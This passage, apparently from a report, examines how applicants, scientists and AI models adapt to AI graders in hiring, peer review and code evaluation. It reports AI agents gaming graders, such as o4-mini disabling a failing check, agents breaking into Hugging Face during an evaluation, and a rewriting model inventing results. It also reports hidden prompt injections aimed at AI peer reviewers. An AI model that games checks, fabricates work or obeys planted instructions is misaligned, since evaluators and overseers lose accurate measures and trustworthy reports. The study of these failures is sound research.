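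The rise in tool use is less certain than the doubling suggests. Only 26 people pasted text in 18 or more of their 20 captions, and they account for about three quarters of all the pasted captions. The difference between the groups equals about ten extra people pasting every time, which could partly be chance. A plausible reason for the rise, though, is that people don't want another person to see them relying on AI. In another experiment by Almog, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when an evaluator could see them doing so, and their performance suffered.

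### Guesses before feedback, and tennis umpires who had it

The captioners seem to have guessed wrong about their graders. Almog and colleagues suggest that the captioners expected humans to prefer concise descriptions. Both graders rewarded length, but the students rewarded it about twice as much as ChatGPT did. The captioners therefore wrote more for ChatGPT, even though it rewarded length less, and they saw no marks during the task that could have corrected them.

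People start to adapt their work to what they believe will score well as soon as they hear that an AI will grade it, whereas an AI model in training changes only after a grader has scored its outputs. If the owner later replaces the grader with a better one, people may carry on as before until their beliefs change. Correcting those beliefs directly can take little effort, as the short writing exercises showed.

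Tennis umpires did receive feedback, and in public. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls and have them settled by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' first calls in 109 matches without the challenge system and 589 matches with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed in both sets of matches, so even unchallenged mistakes could be identified.

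Overturning an umpire's wrong "in" call usually settles who won the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start an argument. Once players could challenge calls, umpires called more close balls in. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls up to 20 mm inside it. The researchers found no evidence that accuracy declined overall.

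Umpires also adjusted during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they were more likely to call later close balls "in". The shift was 11.5 percentage points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call.

This comparison is weaker than an experiment. Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and only seven in the data came before the change. Among only the tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Also, no one reviewed these calls before Hawk-Eye, so umpires might have responded the same way to a human reviewer.

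The study is still useful to the owner of a grader because these umpires knew exactly what the machine measured, and the machine measured it well. Even so, they changed which mistakes they made, apparently to avoid the ones that were more awkward to correct. An owner who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this change. Such a change would matter in hiring or medicine, where one kind of mistake can be much more harmful than the other.

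### Language models that favour their own writing

A job applicant may not need to guess what an AI grader likes, because the applicant can ask the same model to write the application. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this would help. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common, and had several models write a new version of each opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé. The measure of bias was

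self-preference = share of choices for its own summary − share for the other summary

The larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82% after adjusting for features of the text related to quality, such as length and tone. A self-preference of 82% means that a model picks its own summary 91% of the time. The models chose their own summaries even when human judges had preferred the human-written ones.

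Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. Five people each appeared twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked, depending on the occupation.

Most of this advantage may come from using any good model, so applicants may not need to find out which one an employer uses. When the alternative summary came from another language model, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The simulation also removed the information that normally separates candidates, since each person competed against a copy with the same career.

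In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a more realistic task. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. With the CV included, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by an average of 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

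Even differences this small can change who is selected near the cut-off. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used a small model that runs free on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in models, and about two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model. The researchers chose which CVs to match with which jobs, so the results might differ for real applicants, who choose where to apply.

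Pagan and colleagues traced nearly all of the models' preferences to measurable features of the letters. When the graders saw only the letter, the most important feature was how closely it matched the job advertisement, followed by how easy it was to read. An applicant could therefore gain most of the benefit by asking any model for a readable letter that echoes the advertisement.

Switching models takes a few minutes, so even a small expected gain makes it worthwhile. This is gaming, because the applicant's qualifications stay the same. Applicants who don't switch could be at a disadvantage, like hospitals that don't use the coding tools. Applicants may also have a reason to misstate their opinions, because *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found in experiments that AI résumé screeners can favour candidates who express trust in AI over equally qualified ones who don't.

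Employers can reduce an AI grader's self-preference, but a large reduction doesn't necessarily mean better grading. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, its self-preference fell from 82% to 61%. Letting it vote with two small models reduced the figure to 30%. But two voters choosing at random in place of the small models would reduce it from 82% to 41%, so an employer should also check that the panel still recognizes good candidates.

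### Whether the effects hold when a job is at stake

Most participants in these experiments came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had little to lose, and many only imagined that they were applying. Real applicants have more reason to adapt, but also more reason to find out what the employer wants instead of relying on a general belief about AI.

Goergen and colleagues also studied real applicants. They advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, once with an AI as the assessor and once with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7). The average was 4.41 among applicants to the AI version and 4.02 among applicants to the human version. The difference is about as large as in the weaker online studies, but the researchers couldn't guarantee that people were randomly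 assigned to see one advertisement or the other. They also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. Those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved reported adapting more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

The best test with real jobs found little effect on whether applicants completed an interview. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised technology jobs in the United States and invited 2,535 applicants to record answers to interview questions. They randomly told each applicant that either AI or the hiring team would evaluate the recording. Completion was 3 percentage points lower among applicants told that AI would evaluate them. This difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a fall of about 7 points. The recorded format had a much larger effect. Only 40% of applicants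 completed a recorded interview, while 85% of a comparison group with no interview to do confirmed their interest.

Completion rates don't show whether applicants changed their answers. But if many had gamed the AI successfully, its scores should have predicted success poorly. Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found that the AI's scores generally predicted their employment at least twice as well as professional recruiters' scores did. The AI read only transcripts, so voice and appearance couldn't affect its scores. However, about half of these applicants had expected human evaluators, which would reduce any effect of gaming on the scores' accuracy.

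In a much larger experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews in both groups, so the result concerns how people respond to an AI interviewer, not an AI grader. To measure the response to an AI grader, researchers could compare the transcripts of applicants who expected an AI grader with those of applicants who expected a human one. Evaluators would score both sets without knowing which was which.

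## Scientific papers reviewed by AI

Scientists, like job applicants, can test a draft on the kind of model that may later judge it. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work and submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers. AAAI, one of the largest, received about 15,000 papers for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026. It needed over 28,000 people to review the 2026 papers, nearly three times as many as the year before.

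### What the conferences are trying

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first conference-wide trial of AI reviews, which AAAI ran. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search the web, and it criticized and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people made all the decisions.

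In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But participants also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and more nitpicking. Respondents were self-selected and knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors were more enthusiastic than the committee members who judged the papers.

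Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Authors therefore gain little by writing for the AI reviewer, although some respondents already worried that authors would do so.

Two further experiments began in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work unaided, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, then assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, each reviewer had. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have answered their human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews are. Neither conference appears to have published results yet, and neither experiment is designed to show how authors adapt.

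*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a related, completed experiment at ICML, another leading conference. ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a rule allowing limited help. The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule said they had used one in a way it forbade. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment could miss an effect of the help itself.

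Other conferences have different rules. The table is based on AAAI's latest call for papers, AISTATS's *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, ICML's *LLM Policy* and the NeurIPS handbook.

| Conference | Rule on AI in reviewing |
|---|---|
| AAAI-27 | The conference supplies an AI review without a rating, which reviewers see only after submitting their own |
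| AISTATS 2027 | The conference supplies an AI review of factual correctness only, without a score; reviewers may not write reviews with a language model |
| ICLR 2027 | Reviewers may use limited AI help if they disclose it and hand in the assessment they wrote without it |
| ICML 2026 | Each reviewer works under either a ban or a rule that allows help with understanding papers and polishing reviews |
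| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers may not share papers with any language model that the conference has not approved |

Researchers are just as divided. In the AAAI survey, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future, while a survey cited by Baumann and colleagues found that 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

### The case for AI reviewers

The NeurIPS experiments showed how much human reviewers disagree, so human review is a low standard for AI to beat. In the 60 ICLR papers that Baumann and colleagues used, the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.14, and an AI reviewer agreed with a human about as well as another human did.

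AI reviewers can also find errors at a scale that volunteers can't match. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 flaws into published papers, one at a time, and then ran AAAI's review system on the altered papers. The system caught 64% of the flaws, while a model given a single prompt caught 43%. It caught 76% of the errors of correctness and 45% of the flaws in the argument for a paper's significance. No human reviewers took the same test, and a language model judged whether each review had caught the flaw, so the figures are more useful for comparing AI systems with each other than with people.

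King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest case for AI reviews. They used 124 draft papers that university researchers had sent to a Harvard service for comments before submitting them to a journal. The service pays carefully chosen experts to read each draft in full, and 88% of the researchers surveyed rated the reviews as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, in one version with only the experts' instructions. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing who had written each one.

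The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge simply favored AI prose. Studies of earlier or different models have had more mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

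These are good reasons to give authors AI feedback, but weaker reasons to let an AI score decide anything, because the Harvard authors had no reason to write for Claude. Some of their drafts date from 2019, before Claude existed. The service also has Claude give constructive suggestions rather than a verdict, so an author would have gained nothing by pleasing it.

### Rewriting a paper for its AI reviewer

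Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when authors do have such a reason. They randomly chose 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had an AI reviewer review each one and score it from 1 to 10. They then gave the paper and its review to a second model, which could not run experiments, and told it to fix every weakness and aim for a 10. The AI reviewer then scored the new version. They call this *paper laundering*.

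The researchers tried four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which makes 24 combinations. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. The gain is modest, less than a quarter of the distance between a 4 (just below the acceptance threshold) and a 6 (just above it), but it could still decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. Rewrites by GPT-5.4 raised scores more than those by GPT-5.1, whichever model did the reviewing. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits the finding from hiring that models often favour their own writing.

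Three of the four prompts are paraphrases of one another, and the fourth adds an instruction to sway AI reviewers through subtle framing. Most conferences let authors use AI to improve their writing, so they would allow the first three prompts.

Baumann and colleagues address the objection that rewriting makes papers better. They agree that AI can make a paper more readable, but reply that nobody supervised these rewrites, which added no experiments and were meant to please an AI reviewer. They also argue that even clearer papers would do harm if they all became alike.

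They counted words to show that the gains came from style. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" and removed 29. It added 34 emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust" and removed 23. These counts don't establish that style caused the gains, because a paper with more hedges might be describing its results more accurately, and a word count can't show whether an explanation has become easier to follow.

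The rewriting model was also told to add missing comparisons and deeper analysis, and it sometimes made them up. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another a new theorem without a proof. The reviewing models were therefore rewarding some papers for fabricated content, which is worse than rewarding polish. It also means the 0.45 points can't all be attributed to style.

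Baumann and colleagues could have answered the objection directly by having human experts compare the versions without knowing which was the original, but they did not. In a review included in their appendix, GPT-5.1 gave their manuscript 8 out of 10 and listed this omission among its weaknesses.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the science fixed by rewriting only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text. Their program usually wrote four new abstracts, had an AI reviewer score the paper six times with each, kept the best and repeated the process five times. It either kept the abstract's meaning the same, wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerated the paper's claims. Most of the tests used 80 papers that two conferences had rejected.

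With the best of the three strategies, about 38% of these papers received significantly higher scores in a new set of eight reviews. If rewriting had no effect, three attempts per paper would produce such a result for at most about 14% of the papers. Among the papers where rewriting worked, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These figures leave out the failures, so the average gain over all the papers must be lower.

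The AI reviewers also gave higher marks for soundness. A better abstract can't make an experiment sounder, so this is clearer evidence of gaming than the word counts. The method takes about five minutes and costs about $1 per paper. Abstracts tuned to one model also raised scores from others, so an author wouldn't need to know which model a conference uses. But both main reviewing models were small, and a system like AAAI's, which checks a paper in several stages, might be harder to game.

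Rewriting also made papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and compared the lists. The average similarity between two papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 (6.5%). They report 6,903 pairs, the number that 118 papers would form. Since 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, it is unclear which texts they compared. Some convergence is also to be expected when a single model edits everything. Authors who used different models, or edited the results themselves, might converge less.

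### Reviews that resemble one another

Editors ask for several reviews because different reviewers notice different things. If AI reviewers notice the same things, a second AI review adds little. When Baumann and colleagues generated reviews for their 60 papers, two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. For the weaknesses and questions alone, the averages were 0.84 and 0.66. AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers.

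Much of this similarity comes from using one prompt for every review. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 15,899 of the 75,800 real reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 (21%) as fully AI-generated. The average similarity between AI-generated reviews of different papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. Among reviews of similar length, the difference halved, to 0.480 against 0.471. No stock phrase appeared in even 1% of the AI-generated reviews. Reviews are evidently less uniform when reviewers use AI on their own, with different models and prompts, than when a conference runs one system on every paper.

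Reviews with similar wording can also contain different criticisms. A study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, summarized in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), had eight models from different companies review 1,404 conference submissions and examined their criticisms. Even combined, the models' reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. As a panel, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. The study didn't credit the AI reviewers for problems that only they found, so it can't show which group reviewed the papers better.

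Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper. They used a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing would give 0.5. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, average human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and average AI scores had an AUC of 0.710.

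Part of this gap comes from the number of reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and most reviews were human, so the human average was usually less noisy. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751, a gap less than half as large.

Acceptance is also a poor measure for this comparison because area chairs read the human scores before deciding, so those scores would predict the decision even if they were unrelated to the paper's quality. The chairs saw the AI-generated reviews too, but may have discounted any that looked automated. The same problem affects a result from Wei and colleagues, who had nine AI systems act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews the conference had used.

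Even a perfect prediction of the committee's decisions would reproduce the noise in them. Baumann and colleagues cite a follow-up of accepted NeurIPS papers that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, but this result gives little reason to treat the committee's choices as the truth. The AUC figures show that AI-generated reviews carried less weight in ICLR's decisions or agreed with them less, but not that the AI scores were worse judgements of the science.

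### Hidden instructions and borrowed reviews

Some authors have tried a cruder method than rewriting. In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on a website for unpublished papers were found to contain instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable, hidden so that human readers would miss them. Most conferences forbid this. AAAI can ban offenders for several years, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML may reject all papers by anyone who co-wrote a paper with hidden instructions.

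Hidden instructions can only work if reviewers give the paper to a language model, and many do. Of the 14,174 ICLR papers for which Baumann and colleagues analysed decisions, 8,108 (57%) had at least one review that the detector Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. Pangram can be wrong, but it had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that authors had separately alleged were AI-generated. When many reviewers use AI, authors have a reason to write for it even if the conference has never adopted AI review. ICLR (2025) responded to complaints by restating its policy that authors and reviewers must disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the results.

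*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how ICML tried to catch reviews written with language models. The organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. Someone also checked each match by hand. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

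The trap flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML requires authors to nominate a reviewer in return for having their paper reviewed. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been nominated for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers. ICML also deleted the flagged reviews, and it removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

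The trap works only on someone who gives the PDF to a model and copies the result, and the organizers say it is easy to get around. The survey that Dudík reports suggests that the trap missed many people. If 22.5% of all the reviewers under the ban used a language model and the trap caught every one of them, the total of 506 would mean that only about 2,250 of ICML's 17,000 reviewers were under the ban. But the survey also counts milder uses that would leave no trace in the text, and those who answered may not be typical.

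The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS drew more criticism when it adopted a similar trap in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, said that setting a trap on the presumption of bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. He also said that he had initially rejected one paper because he saw the hidden text after converting the paper to another format and assumed the authors had put it there. He withdrew the objection when he found hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, argued that using such traps blames reviewers for deeper problems in the system.

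Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, called the method feasible and said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI reviews without any effort. NeurIPS said it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the paper.

The method was more defensible at ICML, where everyone it caught had explicitly accepted the ban and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban. The penalty is harder to defend, because it also fell on co-authors who had no part in the review. Auer's mistake also shows that once organizers hide instructions in papers, a reviewer who finds one can no longer assume that the authors are cheating. This makes it somewhat easier for authors who are cheating to avoid suspicion.

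### If AI scores decided publication or funding

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that checks for rigour become policy levers once they decide which papers are accepted. A check that only informs readers describes finished work, but scientists will plan their work around a check they must pass to publish. Whoever designs that check is therefore also deciding how scientists spend their time. On this view, the designers have to predict what people will do to pass the check, as well as show that it picks out good papers today.

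AISTATS's AI review checks for errors in proofs, unsupported claims, and tables that don't match the text. Authors can answer most such points with evidence, and they can't fix a proof by rewording the abstract. But if acceptance depended on the number of problems found, authors would be safest claiming very little. AISTATS avoids this by treating the AI review as one input among others and leaving all decisions to people.

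None of these conferences has announced that an AI score will decide which papers it accepts, so the effect on laboratories can only be inferred. Laboratories would probably start by scoring every draft before submission. ICML has already offered authors AI feedback before its deadline, and says the system handled about 4,500 papers in January 2026. Using both of the rewriting methods described above on 100 papers would cost about $125. A large laboratory could easily assign someone to run them, much as British universities appointed staff to manage the national research assessment.

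Some of that work would improve the science, because AI reviewers find real mistakes. The rest would mostly cancel out, since a conference with a fixed number of places would accept the same papers if every paper gained 0.45 points. In the experiments, however, some papers gained much more than others and a few lost points, so rewriting would reorder the papers near the cut-off. Laboratories that didn't rewrite their papers would fall behind, as hospitals without coding software can.

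AI review could also change which projects researchers choose, which would be a slower and more serious change. AAAI's system was weakest at catching flaws in a paper's significance, and the most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. If scores depended mainly on what these systems assess well, a laboratory would do best to spend its time testing a safe idea thoroughly. It might hire more engineers to run standard comparisons and take on fewer students with unusual questions. This is another case of the multitask problem, in which originality is the unmeasured work. Studying how papers are rewritten would not reveal this change, because projects that laboratories never started would not produce papers.

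Laboratories might also submit more papers, because when scores are noisy, two versions of a paper have a better chance of acceptance than one. AAAI now treats submitting near-duplicates rewritten by AI as a punishable offence, calling them attempts to get "multiple lottery tickets", and limits each author to ten papers. ICML threatens to reject every paper an offender has co-authored, which gives group leaders a reason to approve every submission themselves or to put their names on fewer.

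Scientists could also start keeping more records. NeurIPS requested evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, 12.7% of the total, and warned that they might be rejected without it. Scientists who expect such requests would save drafts and notes that they now throw away. This would be a bigger burden for a student working alone than for a group with an administrator.

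Researchers and universities would probably adapt more to AI grading of grant applications than to AI review of papers. An author can send a rejected paper to another conference within months, but a single grant can pay a laboratory's salaries for years. So a university would have more reason to hire specialists to tailor grant applications to an AI grader than to tailor papers to one.

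## Code and policy advice graded by AI

People can check an AI's grade for computer code by running the code, but they can't test a memo recommending a housing policy this way. The memo's forecast may take years to succeed or fail, and by then other events will have affected the outcome. There is also much more evidence about gaming in code than in policy work, because developers already grade code automatically in large volumes.

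### Passing the tests and being worth merging

Programmers on a shared project propose each change as a *pull request*, which contains the changed lines (the patch) and a description. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions. Most projects also have automated tests, which check that the code produces the expected results on chosen inputs.

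SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and grades each patch only by whether it passes tests based on the original human fix. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 patches by five AI models. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

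The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR so divided each model's merge rate by 68%, which means a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not worth merging. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

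This comparison puts the models at one disadvantage, because they didn't get the comments and chance to revise that human programmers usually get. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. Maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches.

An earlier comparison by METR (2025) found that code could pass a project's tests and still not be ready to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a patch that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with 1.3 hours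 for a person to do the whole task.

Neither study is evidence of gaming. In the earlier one, the model never saw the tests, and METR excluded runs in which the model had found the human solution online. The gap is closer to the multitask problem, since tests measure whether code works but mostly don't measure whether the next programmer can understand it. METR suggests that training on automatically scored tasks could widen the gap by making models better at the scored part of the job.

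Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a pull request may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been rare in the 2026 study. Maintainers read failed patches for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why no test of a program's output could replace a maintainer. A project wanted all its warnings to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the screen. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of that warning.

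FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write the tasks and criteria. Tests check what the code does, and a language model checks qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero. Cognition, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, says that FrontierCode passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, a competing benchmark.

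### What AI reviewers of code miss

An AI reviewer can assess things that tests don't, but it can also approve code that will fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI systems that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. The code judge rated each of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so the program would crash under sustained use. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1.

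Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised its error handling as defensive. The judge had noticed the faulty error handling but misunderstood its effect, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not help. Both programs might also have passed a short test, since a memory leak takes time to cause a crash and a discarded error leaves no visible sign. Some faults in code can therefore take weeks or months to appear.

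Wahi tried to bring the judge closer to the reference marks by rewriting its instructions. The judge exactly matched the reference marks for 25 of 54 directories (46.3%) at the start, and for no more after four rewrites. The number rose to 28 (51.9%) when the judge had to give its reasons before its mark. That increase is too small to prove much, and another AI model had supplied the reference marks for 39 of the directories.

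Other evidence on AI judges of code is mixed, according to the review of earlier work in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). The same judge can change its verdict when it is rerun or the prompt is reworded. In one study, a judge correctly assessed only 55.4% of security patches designed to deceive it. Graders that run code and graders that only read it have different strengths, and they work best together.

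Many AI-written changes get little human attention, so maintainers may not catch what an AI reviewer misses. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and AI agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. At least 248,641 of them (8.8%) had an AI review. In 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it.

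Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left more comments on their own pull requests than on others, by 58% to 65% on average. This seems to contrast with the hiring experiments, in which models preferred their own writing. However, a small number of heavily criticized pull requests accounted for most of the extra comments. The same product may also use different models for writing and reviewing, and the number of comments doesn't show whether the reviewer found the important faults.

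In a survey of 239 software practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. They said they relied more on their own reasoning about a change than on tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve it. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers with many pull requests waiting may be less careful in practice.

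### Gaming in graded code

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has looked directly for gaming in the records of its past tests of AI agents. It used a language model to search the records, and people checked each success that the model flagged. In their introduction to the results, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. They separate *solution contamination*, in which a model obtains the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it passes the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

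CAISI doesn't consider whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. NIST explains that a loophole spoils the measurement either way and puts models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage. This approach matches the definition of gaming used for people and institutions.

Successful cheating was rare in these records. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of attempts succeeded because the model had looked up a solution, and at least 0.2% succeeded through grader gaming. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, grader gaming accounted for at least 4.8% of attempts. The true rates may be higher because the search may have missed cases. The figures come from models that were current in 2025.

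Averages also hide differences between models. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* attributes all the cases it found on SWE-bench Verified to one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the grader on 5 of 498 tasks. In one case, o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of fixing the fault behind it. In the cybersecurity tasks, by contrast, several models found the same few loopholes. Fixing those loopholes would have removed much of the problem for every model.

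Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. A low success rate may therefore reflect how well the evaluator protected the grader more than how the models behave, and the same models might succeed much more often against a carelessly built grader. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

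Benchmark owners have begun to adjust their scoring. The newer version of FrontierCode lets models use the internet but gives a zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

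A model can game an AI grader without hacking anything or even breaking a rule. Wahi describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In one system, the agent being instructed read contract clauses and explained which ones broke company policy, and an AI judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain terms, and the rewriting model began to put a standard introduction full of them in front of every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

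This is a clear case of gaming, because Wahi had a separate measure of the work. The exact size of the jump is less certain, because the two rates probably cover different cases. Each compliance test set had fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 can produce both percentages. The example comes from compliance review, but a judge that reads the comments in a program could also give higher scores for certain terms.

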